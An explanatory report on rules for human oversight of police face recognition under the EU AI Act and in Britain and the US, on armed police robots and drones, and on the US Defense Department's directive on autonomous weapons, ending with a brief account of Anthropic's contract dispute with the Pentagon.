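Annex II of the EU AI Act lists terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not ordinary theft or burglary. Even for permitted aims, police may use real-time face recognition only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so a force cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before running the search.

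The exceptions have no effect until a member state passes a law that allows them. The state may allow all three, some of them or none, and its law must specify the offences covered. The police force must then assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an urgent case, the force may start using the system before registering it, but must still complete the assessment first.

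For each use, the force must also get prior permission from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. That authority needs objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate, and must keep the search's duration, area and targets to the minimum. Under the European Commission's *Recital 35*, the authorisation should be "express and specific". In *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, the Czech lawyer Preuss (2026) describes an early decision that relied on this recital. The court, which Preuss does not name, examined the limits on place and time, the safeguards and whether a less intrusive method would do.

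In urgent cases, police may start using face recognition without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data and results. A demonstration rarely lasts 24 hours, so an urgent search at one can be over before the authority rules on it. The Act does not void an arrest made in the meantime, and the person arrested would have to rely on national criminal procedure.

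The authorisation requirement lets a judge block a whole operation, which may scan many thousands of faces, but the judge never sees the matches. Once there is a match, Article 5(3) also bars police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. The word "solely" leaves the same gap as in data protection law, because the rule may not cover a decision by an officer who merely glances at the two photographs.

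Police must report each use to two national regulators. The regulators send the Commission yearly figures on the number of authorisation decisions and their results, among other things, which should show whether judges approve nearly every request.

### Two people to confirm a match

Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule covers remote identification, whether live or from recordings. One of the two may be the person operating the system, according to the recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

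Suppose one checker lets through 20% of wrong matches. Two checkers who made their mistakes independently would let through only 4%. In practice, both would look at the same two similar faces and often make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller. It would disappear if the second checker simply trusted the first.

The police may be exempt from the requirement that two people confirm a match. In the text published by the European Commission, the requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A parliament can therefore exempt authorities whose mistakes can lead to wrongful detention, while a private stadium would still have to comply.

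Article 26(10) governs searches of recorded footage for a suspect or convicted person. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires police to seek authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, and to delete the data if the authority refuses. The search must be linked to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, and again police may not base an adverse decision solely on the output. But police need no authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. That exception covers the kind of search that led to the best-known wrongful arrests, in which police used software to identify an unknown thief from a picture.

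Both articles impose duties on high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed until December 2027.

### What member states have done

Germany has allowed the exceptions at state level. Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and its police began live searches in the district around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025. They look for missing people, victims of crimes such as kidnapping and people who pose a terrorist threat, and a judge must approve the search. This is close to what the Act's drafters intended. Sweden's government has drafted legislation to give its police similar powers.

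Italy restricted the technology more than the Act did. In 2021 it suspended the use of face recognition cameras in public places, and it later extended the suspension to the end of 2025. Police could still use such cameras with the data protection authority's approval, and courts and prosecutors did not need that approval.

Hungary moved in the opposite direction. In March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that break the country's "child protection" law, a ban aimed at the Budapest Pride march, and allowed police to use face recognition for all petty offences. Attending a banned march could bring a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Petty offences fall far below the Annex II threshold, so using live recognition against marchers would breach the Act. But Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute for matching, which lets the government argue that the search is not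 in real time. Civil liberties groups replied that the matching could be fast enough to count as real-time. If the government is right, the search would fall under Article 26(10), which does not yet apply.

Well over 100,000 people marched that June, and the police later announced that they would take no action against participants. Organisers and marchers had relied on their numbers for protection, as crowds usually do. Face recognition removes one of the main obstacles to punishing a crowd of that size, the difficulty of identifying the people in it. Whether they are punished then depends entirely on whether officials are willing to do it.

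### Britain's rule that an officer decides

Britain has no statute specifically about police face recognition. Forces mount cameras on vans or street furniture, and software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. If it finds a likely match, it alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to speak to the person. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* calls the technology "a real-time aid" for officers. They remain in the loop because an alert has no effect unless an officer acts on it. An arrest also needs reasonable grounds for suspicion under ordinary police law.

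In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held an early trial of face recognition unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also held that the force still had a duty to investigate whether the software was biased, even though an officer checked each match, because people misidentify faces too.

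Use has grown quickly since then. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 1,010 arrests from more than 3.5 million scanned faces for the calendar year. Total arrests since the start had passed 2,100 by the time the force defeated a legal challenge to its policy, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

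Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to another 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Home Office reports a 10.5% fall in local crime over the same period, but comparing one area with its own previous year is weak evidence that the cameras caused the fall. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports plans for similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Biometric Update's news listing *National Physical Laboratory* reports that Essex Police paused its deployments over possible accuracy and bias problems.

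In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office promises a law under which police may use face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules, and a code of practice would set the details. The announcement does not list an officer's decision among the safeguards and mentions one only in a supporting quotation from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who welcomes "a real police officer making the final decision".

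The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) confirms that the law would also cover other public bodies and similar technologies. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) says the Police Reform Bill would introduce these measures for England and Wales. techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* (2025) reports that the earlier consultation asked whether senior officers or an independent body should authorise some uses. William Webster, who oversees police biometrics, welcomed the plans but asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice and which safeguards the statute itself would contain. The second question, raised in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation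 response* (2026), matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act of Parliament.

The Home Office is also planning to use live face recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, which need not involve a crime. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that the3million, a group representing EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could cause people to be wrongly flagged. An officer comparing faces would not catch such an error, because the camera would have identified the right person and only the record would be wrong.

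### How many alerts are wrong

A system that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alerts, because almost no one who walks past is on the watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, 10 of them are on the watchlist, and the system recognises 9 of those 10. If it wrongly flags one in 6,000 of the others, it produces about 17 false alerts. Officers then receive about 26 alerts, of which 9 (35%) are correct.

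The figure of one in 6,000 comes from a test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, using a watchlist of 10,000 faces. Computer Weekly reports that the rate fell to one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000, since a shorter list has fewer people a passer-by might resemble. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police forces, advises a rate of one in 1,000 or lower in most situations. The Metropolitan Police reports a much lower rate in use, about one in 300,000.

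| False alert rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 (police guidance limit) | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 1 in 6,000 (test, 10,000 on watchlist) | 17 | 9 | 35% |
| 1 in 60,000 (test, 1,000 on watchlist) | 1.7 | 9 | 84% |
| 1 in 300,000 (London, in use) | 0.3 | 9 | 96% |

The share of alerts that are correct depends as much on the number of wanted people in the crowd as on the software. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one alert, which was false. The false alert rate was therefore very low, even though no alert was correct. Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and reported 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition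 contributed to murder rate drop*. In Croydon, Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert among 470,000 faces.

An officer's check is most useful in the second row of the table. If officers dismissed 80% of the false alerts and 10% of the correct ones, they would stop about three innocent people and eight wanted ones, so 71% of stops would be justified. Officers did much worse in the early London trials. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, cites a study commissioned by the Metropolitan Police in which officers stopped people on the basis of 22 matches they had judged good enough to act on, and 14 of those matches were wrong.

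The software has improved greatly since then, and false alerts in London are now so rare that most officers will hardly ever see one. This spares many people a pointless stop, but rare errors are also easier to miss, as in the luggage-search experiments.

The remaining errors may affect some racial groups more than others. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that 8 of the 10 false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's annual review involved black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were black. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 1 time in 20 if the share was half, but only about 1 time in 600 if it was 30%. In the laboratory test, false matches were also significantly more common for black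 people, but only at more permissive settings.

### Wrongful arrests after a person agreed with the software

Most of the known wrongful arrests come from searches of recorded images. At a live stop, an officer can check the person's identity documents and let them go, though not always quickly. In 2024, officers held Shaun Thompson, a London community worker, for more than 20 minutes after he was wrongly flagged near London Bridge, even though he showed them identification. A search of recorded footage may lead police to someone's home months after the crime, when an alibi is harder to prove.

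Police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family near Detroit in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a blurry image of the thief with Williams's old driving licence photograph. A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and police held him for about 30 hours.

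Detroit police made a similar mistake with Porcha Woodruff in 2023. The victim of a carjacking picked her photograph from a line-up after a face recognition search. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. In New York in 2025, a witness picked out Trevis Williams after a face recognition search, although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described and his phone data placed him miles away.

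In a similar British case, *The Guardian* reported in early 2026 that Thames Valley Police had arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. The force said officers had made their own visual comparison after the software produced the match.

In each case, the software and the person who confirmed its match were both misled by a resemblance. The software searches millions of photographs for the people who look most like the offender. If the offender is not in the database, everyone it finds is innocent. If one person in a million resembles the offender closely enough to fool a witness, a database of 20 million photographs would contain about 20 such people, and the software is very good at finding them. Asking a witness or an officer whether the faces look alike therefore adds almost no evidence. A useful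 check draws on something the software did not use, such as height, phone records or where the person was that day.

By early 2025, reporters had found at least eight wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States. That is few compared with the number of searches, but police often do not disclose that they used the software, so nobody knows the true figure. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police even if it is fully accurate. That wider claim rests on what a government could do with a fully accurate system, so the wrongful arrests do not support it.

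### American rules against arrest on a match alone

The United States has no general federal law on the subject, but several states limit what police can do with a match. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, bars police from using a match as the only basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion needed for an arrest. Police must also have independently obtained evidence. Washington state and Maine have similar rules.

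A weak version of this rule would not have helped Robert Williams, because the detective could have pointed to the line-up as additional evidence. Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and agreeing that police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face search or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Before police show a witness the photograph of a person found through a face search, they must have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The department must also train its officers in the technology's risks and review all cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

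This standard is more demanding than the EU's. Under Article 14(5), two people must agree with the software's match, while Detroit's officers must look for other evidence. That takes longer, and police will sometimes have to leave a correctly identified thief alone because they find none. For a crime such as shoplifting, these drawbacks seem acceptable.

Local rules of this kind are easy to evade if nobody monitors compliance. A 2022 New Orleans ordinance limited face searches to specific suspects in violent crimes, but *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that the city's police had been receiving live alerts on their phones from a private network of more than 200 cameras. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the report. A federal court can enforce the Detroit settlement for only four years, so from mid-2028 the city will be free to weaken the policy unless the state legislature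 has made it law.

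## Police robots and the decision to use force

On 7 July 2016 a gunman named Micah Johnson killed five police officers during a march in Dallas and then held out against the police. When negotiations failed, officers used a bomb disposal robot to place a pound of C-4 explosive behind a wall next to Johnson and detonated it, killing him. No American police department had killed anyone with a robot before. The Congressional Research Service (2016) identifies the machine as a Remotec Andros, a remote-controlled robot with a camera and an arm.

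People made every decision in Dallas. Police chief David Brown said he himself had chosen to use the robot, according to the Texas radio station KFYO, and a grand jury later brought no charges. But the US Constitution did not require the chief's approval. The legal site FindLaw explains that courts ask whether the suspect posed an imminent threat and whether deadly force was warranted, regardless of whether the officer used a gun or a robot. According to The Week's *The rise and regulation of killer police robots*, law professor Elizabeth Joh said after the killing that the country had no framework for judging when robotic force is reasonable.

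### California's approval procedure

Ten years later, most American cities and states still have no law against armed police robots or drones. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, writes that lawmakers and residents are only now noticing the gap. California does regulate how police acquire and use such machines, through the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021), known as AB 481. A local police department must go through four steps:

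1. It lists the equipment it has or wants that the Act classes as military. The categories include "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles" and "weaponized aircraft, vessels, or vehicles of any kind".
2. It writes a policy stating the purpose, permitted uses, cost and training for each type, and publishes the draft at least 30 days before a public hearing.
3. The elected body, usually a city council, votes on the policy as an ordinance. It may approve equipment only if no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe.
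4. The department reports every year on uses, complaints, violations and costs, and holds a public meeting. If a type of equipment has not met the Act's standards, the elected body must refuse to renew its approval or change the policy.

AB 481 does not ban any weapon or require a human operator. A council could approve an armed robot, as long as it did so in public. The approval requirement applies only to local forces. State agencies must write a policy but do not need anyone to approve it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Guidance re* (2024).

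The Act's category of unmanned vehicles covers those that are "remotely piloted", which implies that someone steers them. A patrol robot that navigates by itself arguably falls outside this category, so an unarmed one might not be subject to the procedure unless the council added it to the list, which the Act allows. An armed one would still count as a weaponized vehicle.

### San Francisco's two votes

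San Francisco's police had 17 robots, mostly for bomb disposal and looking inside buildings, when AB 481 required them to write a policy. A city supervisor (an elected councillor) proposed a sentence barring robots from using force against anyone. The department replaced it with one that allowed them to use deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would work as well.

On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Halts Lethal Robot Policy* (Grimes, 2022) reports that only the chief, the assistant chief of operations and the deputy chief of special operations could have authorised a killing. The chief, William Scott, defended the power as a last resort against mass violence in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots*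 (2022).

A week later, after protests at City Hall and worldwide news coverage, the board banned deadly force by robots and sent the question back to a committee. *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reports that the vote was unanimous, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a campaign group, reports that it was 8 to 3. The board passed the final ordinance on 13 December.

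The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still states that robots "will not be used as a deadly force option". It describes them as remotely controlled, lets only trained operators use them and requires a log of every deployment. It does not prohibit mounting pepper spray or a Taser on a robot, and it does not mention autonomy. The department's report that it owns no weaponized vehicles is technically true, but it has two "pan disrupters", steel tubes that fit on a robot and use a shotgun shell to fire water into suspicious packages. The Dallas case showed that a bomb squad can turn a robot into a weapon within hours, so rules on how police use robots matter more than rules on what they buy.

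Oakland's police had asked for similar permission that autumn to load a robot's disrupter with live shotgun rounds in emergencies. They dropped the idea in October 2022, after it became public.

Both reversals suggest that the hearing was the most effective part of AB 481. The technology did not change between San Francisco's two votes, but many more people had heard about it by the second. The yearly review has been less reliable. Supervisor Dean Preston complained that the department had skipped it for 2023, according to the local news site 48 Hills. A ballot measure has since let the city's police adopt some new technology without the board's approval, although the state's procedure still applies. In June 2026 the supervisors approved the latest report 11 to 0 (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy*, 2026).

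### Bills, the federal drone rule and company promises

New York City's council considered a much shorter rule in March 2021, after an outcry over a police robot dog. The bill would have barred the city's police from using or threatening to use "a robot armed with any weapon", or any robot in a way substantially likely to cause death or serious injury, according to Wood, in *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill that would*. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the bill as a model, but the council did not pass it. Governing, a magazine on state and local government, reported that a later bill in the state legislature went further by covering unarmed police robots that "may potentially cause injury".

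Other bills mainly target the public. A Massachusetts proposal would ban making, selling or using robots with mounted weapons, with exceptions for defence contractors and police bomb squads. Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots* reports that the bill would also stop police from using robots to threaten or restrain people. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a 2025 Montana bill that would apply to everyone, including local police.

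Legislators have done more about drones. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) counted 20 states with laws on police drones, most of them about search warrants. Seven of those states, Illinois, Kentucky, Maine, Minnesota, North Dakota, Utah and Virginia, addressed weapons on drones. North Dakota bans only lethal weapons, which leaves the same gap as San Francisco's policy.

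Federal aviation law fills part of the gap elsewhere. Section 363 of a 2018 statute prohibits flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The section does not apply to ground robots, and it is debatable whether pepper spray counts as a dangerous weapon. A 2025 bill backed by the National Police Association would remove what the association calls a roadblock to "de-escalation" drones for police. But in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a spending bill that would stop the Department of Homeland Security from buying or equipping armed drones. The House corrected the text because the first version would also have applied to the Pentagon, according to ArcaMax.

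Where no law covers arming robots, manufacturers decide whether to allow it. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, reports that Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots, and that Boston Dynamics says it will revoke the licence of any customer who arms one. Ghost Robotics made no such pledge and has built a robot dog with a rifle for the military. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser drone in 2022 even though its own ethics board had rejected the idea, then paused the work after a backlash.

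A company can drop these promises whenever it wants. In June 2026 EFF reported that Adam Bry, the head of Skydio, had called it "ultimately misguided" for a company to ban uses such as arming drones. Bry was talking about the military, but Skydio is also a leading supplier of drones to police departments. EFF also reported that the company Campus Guardian Angel would test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn that are designed to crash into an attacker or fire irritants.

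### An operator, an officer's approval or a ban

A rule on police robots can require a human operator, require a named senior officer to approve the use of force, or ban the weapon or the force altogether. These options have different effects, though lawmakers often treat them as degrees of the same protection.

| Rule | Human operator | Approval of force | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 481 | Assumed in one category | None for each use | None |
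| San Francisco, November 2022 | Trained operator | Chief or one of two other senior officers | None |
| San Francisco, in force | Trained operator | None | Deadly force by robots |
| New York City bill, 2021 | Not mentioned | None | Armed robots and uses likely to kill or seriously injure |
| Federal drone rule | Not mentioned | FAA may allow exceptions | Dangerous weapons on drones |

An approval rule gives the individual veto to one of the few officers a mayor can most easily replace. An operator rule gives it to someone of lower rank, who may find it harder to refuse. A ban gives nobody a veto over the machine, but it protects the collective veto best, because a government that wants to use force still needs officers willing to use it.

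Another advantage of a ban is that it applies whether a person or software makes the decision. The other two requirements become unclear as robots operate with less human control. Isaacs and colleagues describe a range from robots that an operator steers throughout, to robots that travel alone while someone watches, to robots that are given a general goal and carry it out. A chief could authorise deadly force and leave the software to choose the moment. An "operator" might only start the robot. The US military has a formal definition of an autonomous weapon, but none of the rules in the table uses one.

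Some of this silence was deliberate. After Dallas, the ACLU called force by fully autonomous police robots a separate issue that the country was "far from ready to contemplate". Isaacs and colleagues would rule out autonomous lethal weapons for police entirely. If a city insists on arming remotely controlled robots, they propose locking the weapon so that the operator cannot fire it until a supervisor has approved the use of force and certified that it complies with the rules. They would also require an independent public review after every use.

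### Whether distance reduces force

Police argue for robots mainly on safety grounds. An officer who is not in the room cannot be shot, and so has less reason to shoot first. Distance may give negotiators more time, and a robot can get close enough to use a Taser where an officer would have to rely on a gun. In 2016 the Los Angeles County sheriff's department used a robot to take a gun from a barricaded man without firing a shot.

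Critics answer that force becomes easier to use when the target is a figure on a screen. When several people watch the same video, each may feel less responsible for the result, although Isaacs and colleagues concede that a group in a quiet room may also decide more calmly. The ACLU worries mainly about overuse. It fears that police would buy the robots for rare emergencies and then find other uses for them.

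There is little evidence for either side. One killing in Dallas cannot settle the question, and studies of military drone crews may not apply to police. In March 2026, a member of the police oversight commission in Santa Ana, California, asked whether drones reduce the use of force, and a police commander replied that no data currently supported this (City of Santa Ana, 2026). Both sides could be right if robots made force less likely in each standoff but led police to start more standoffs.

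The critics have the stronger legal argument. American law gives officers wide latitude because they make split-second decisions while in danger. An operator a street away is in no danger, and a suspect who shoots at a robot has threatened only property. The standard for force used through a robot should therefore be stricter than the standard for force used in person, but the constitutional test does not automatically require this.

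### Drones that arrive first

The fastest change in 2025 and 2026 has been in unarmed drones. Under a "drone as first responder" programme, a drone takes off from a rooftop or dock when someone calls the emergency number, and often arrives before any officer. Chula Vista, California, began the practice in 2018. Its drones reached the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 minutes for patrol units, and operators closed nearly a quarter of calls without sending anyone. In one case, a drone operator saw that a man reported to be waving a gun was holding a lighter, and told the officers who were on their way to him.

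EFF's *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (2026) points out that many flights answer minor calls about homeless people or loud music. Cities have reacted very differently:

- Minneapolis rejected a free 75-day trial with Skydio in July 2026, when its council split 6 to 6, according to sUAS News' *‘Eyes in the sky’* (2026).
- San Diego's council voted unanimously that month to accept a donated robotic tactical vehicle, as Police1's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* (2026) reports.
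- St. Paul halted an expansion of its police drone programme in September.
- Oceanside, California, added two drones the same month, after a pilot had halved response times for the most urgent calls (Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026)).

The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records about 1,122 drone flights between January and August 2025, but only seven uses of small throwable robots in the whole year. The department's draft drone order, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), is one of the few police texts to mention autonomy. It defines a drone as an aircraft "controlled remotely or autonomously" and forbids using one "as a force option", which covers Tasers and pepper spray as well as bombs. But it provides only that sworn officers "should" operate the drones. The city's Police Commission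 resisted approving the order in September, mainly over surveillance concerns (48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026)).

Police departments that fly unarmed drones already have the aircraft, docks and operators they would need for armed ones. In many places, arming the drones would require only a new attachment, a change of policy and the FAA's consent. Arming them could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation the police need. Isaacs and colleagues cite predictions that one officer will supervise dozens of robots. If each officer supervised 30, ten could do work that now takes 300, and none of the rules in the table limits how many robots one officer may supervise.

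San Francisco's draft gives operators an unusual right to decline any mission, or part of one, because of policy, safety or aviation rules. The right would not cover an operator who believed that an order was lawful and safe but wrong.

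## The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons

The US military has had a formal definition of an autonomous weapon since November 2012, when the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The department reissued the directive in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another update in June 2026. The directive classifies weapons by how much they do without a person and sets out who must approve those that choose their own targets. It does not require a human operator in the loop, although a defence official said that under the directive there has always been one, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

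The directive binds only the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), so it does not apply to police forces. But it covers non-lethal as well as lethal force and makes no exception for operations inside the United States, so it would apply if federal troops used armed robots against a crowd there. It does not cover unarmed machines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, cyber weapons or mines.

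### Three classes of weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of the directive, classifies weapons by the operator's role, regardless of the weapons' technology.

| Class | What the weapon does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Is intended to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | In the loop |
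| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and attacks targets, but lets an operator stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
| Autonomous | Once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | Out of the loop, unless supervised |

The directive classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they keep attacking unless somebody stops them. A semi-autonomous weapon can still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones and time its shots by itself. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous, even though nobody controls it after launch, because a person chose the target.

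The word "intended" makes a weapon's class depend partly on how its operators are ordered to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets and hunt in a swarm under one operator. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decided whether to attack each target. The drone is therefore reportedly semi-autonomous because of how people choose to use it. Under the directive, commanders may not switch such a weapon to autonomous use without approval. Switching would require far fewer operators to approve attacks, and might not require any new equipment.

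### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (entry into operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the development review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the fielding review.

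Before development, the officials check the design and the test plans. The design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keep failures to an acceptable level. The weapon must be designed to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and to stop or request the operator's input if it cannot. A preliminary legal review must also be complete.

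Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must confirm that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They must also confirm that operators have proper training and a clear way to switch functions off, and that lawyers have completed a full legal review. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets can require a new review before development and another before fielding.

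Under the directive, three officials approve a type of weapon, but nobody has to approve each attack. Finnish authorities similarly approve an automated procedure but not each decision. The officials can veto a new weapon, but the president can replace them.

Four groups of weapons do not need these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they fire only at equipment;
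- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemption that protects crews makes sense because sailors could not approve each shot at a salvo of missiles quickly enough. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is broader in one respect, since it doesn't require the attack to be sudden or overwhelming. "Equipment" presumably includes an enemy aircraft with a pilot inside, so exempt weapons can still kill people.

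The deputy secretary of defense can also waive both reviews in cases of "urgent military need", though the general requirement of human judgement still applies. But deputy secretaries signed the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive, so the same office has been able to both waive the reviews and rewrite them.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Congress gets more information. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists laws that require notice of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

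### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The requirement of human judgement applies to every weapon the directive covers, including fully autonomous ones. If it meant that a person had to approve each attack, no autonomous weapon could meet it, and the two reviews would have no purpose. The directive also requires a weapon to obtain "additional operator input" if it cannot keep within its commander's intentions, which would be unnecessary if an operator already had to approve every attack.

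The Congressional Research Service reads the directive the same way. Human judgement requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander who studies an area, sets limits on time and distance, and then launches a weapon may have exercised enough judgement, even if the weapon later selects ten targets on its own.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over weapons, has objected that "judgment" is weaker than "control" and that the directive never defines "appropriate". The US government defends the vagueness as deliberate, and argued in a 2018 paper that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and type of warfare. It has also argued that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and harm fewer civilians.

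The Pentagon is right that requiring a single level of human judgement would work badly, because a rule strict enough for a crowded street would leave a ship defenceless against missiles. That is a reason to have several rules, such as one for missile defence and a stricter one for weapons that attack people. The directive's criteria for senior review already distinguish between attacking people and attacking equipment, so its requirements for human judgement could do the same.

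The 2023 revision did not resolve this. It lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles for AI, a flowchart and a working group to advise the reviewers, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Pentagon said the policy does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The revision also changed "human operator", the term in the 2012 definition quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, to "operator". The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so this change is less alarming than it looks.

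### A swarm and a scattered tank formation

Just Security gives an example in which the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons becomes unclear. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. At launch, the swarm seems to be semi-autonomous because the commander has selected a "specific target group", which the directive defines as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which makes the swarm harder to classify.

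If the tanks have been driving away at 30 km/h for 20 minutes, they could be anywhere within 10 km of their original position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Suppose the formation had ten tanks and another unit has hidden ten more in the same area. If the drones cannot tell the two groups apart and so attack at random, about half of their targets will be tanks that nobody selected.

If the drones can recognise the original ten tanks, the commander's choice arguably still covers each of them. But if they attack any tank they find, they are choosing from a type of target, which the directive expressly excludes from its definition of a target group. The swarm would then be acting as an autonomous weapon, possibly without the approval it needs. Just Security adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then broke the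 laws of war.

The directive's general rule on engagements partly answers this question. If the commander intended to destroy only that formation and the drones can no longer identify it, they must stop or ask for further input. If the enemy is jamming their radio link, they cannot ask and must stop. A commander could avoid this by ordering an attack on "any tank in the valley" from the start, but the swarm would then need senior review. Better image recognition would help drones follow each tank after a person selects it, but not while the tank is out of sight.

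### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with the AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. That date comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarising a later court judgment.

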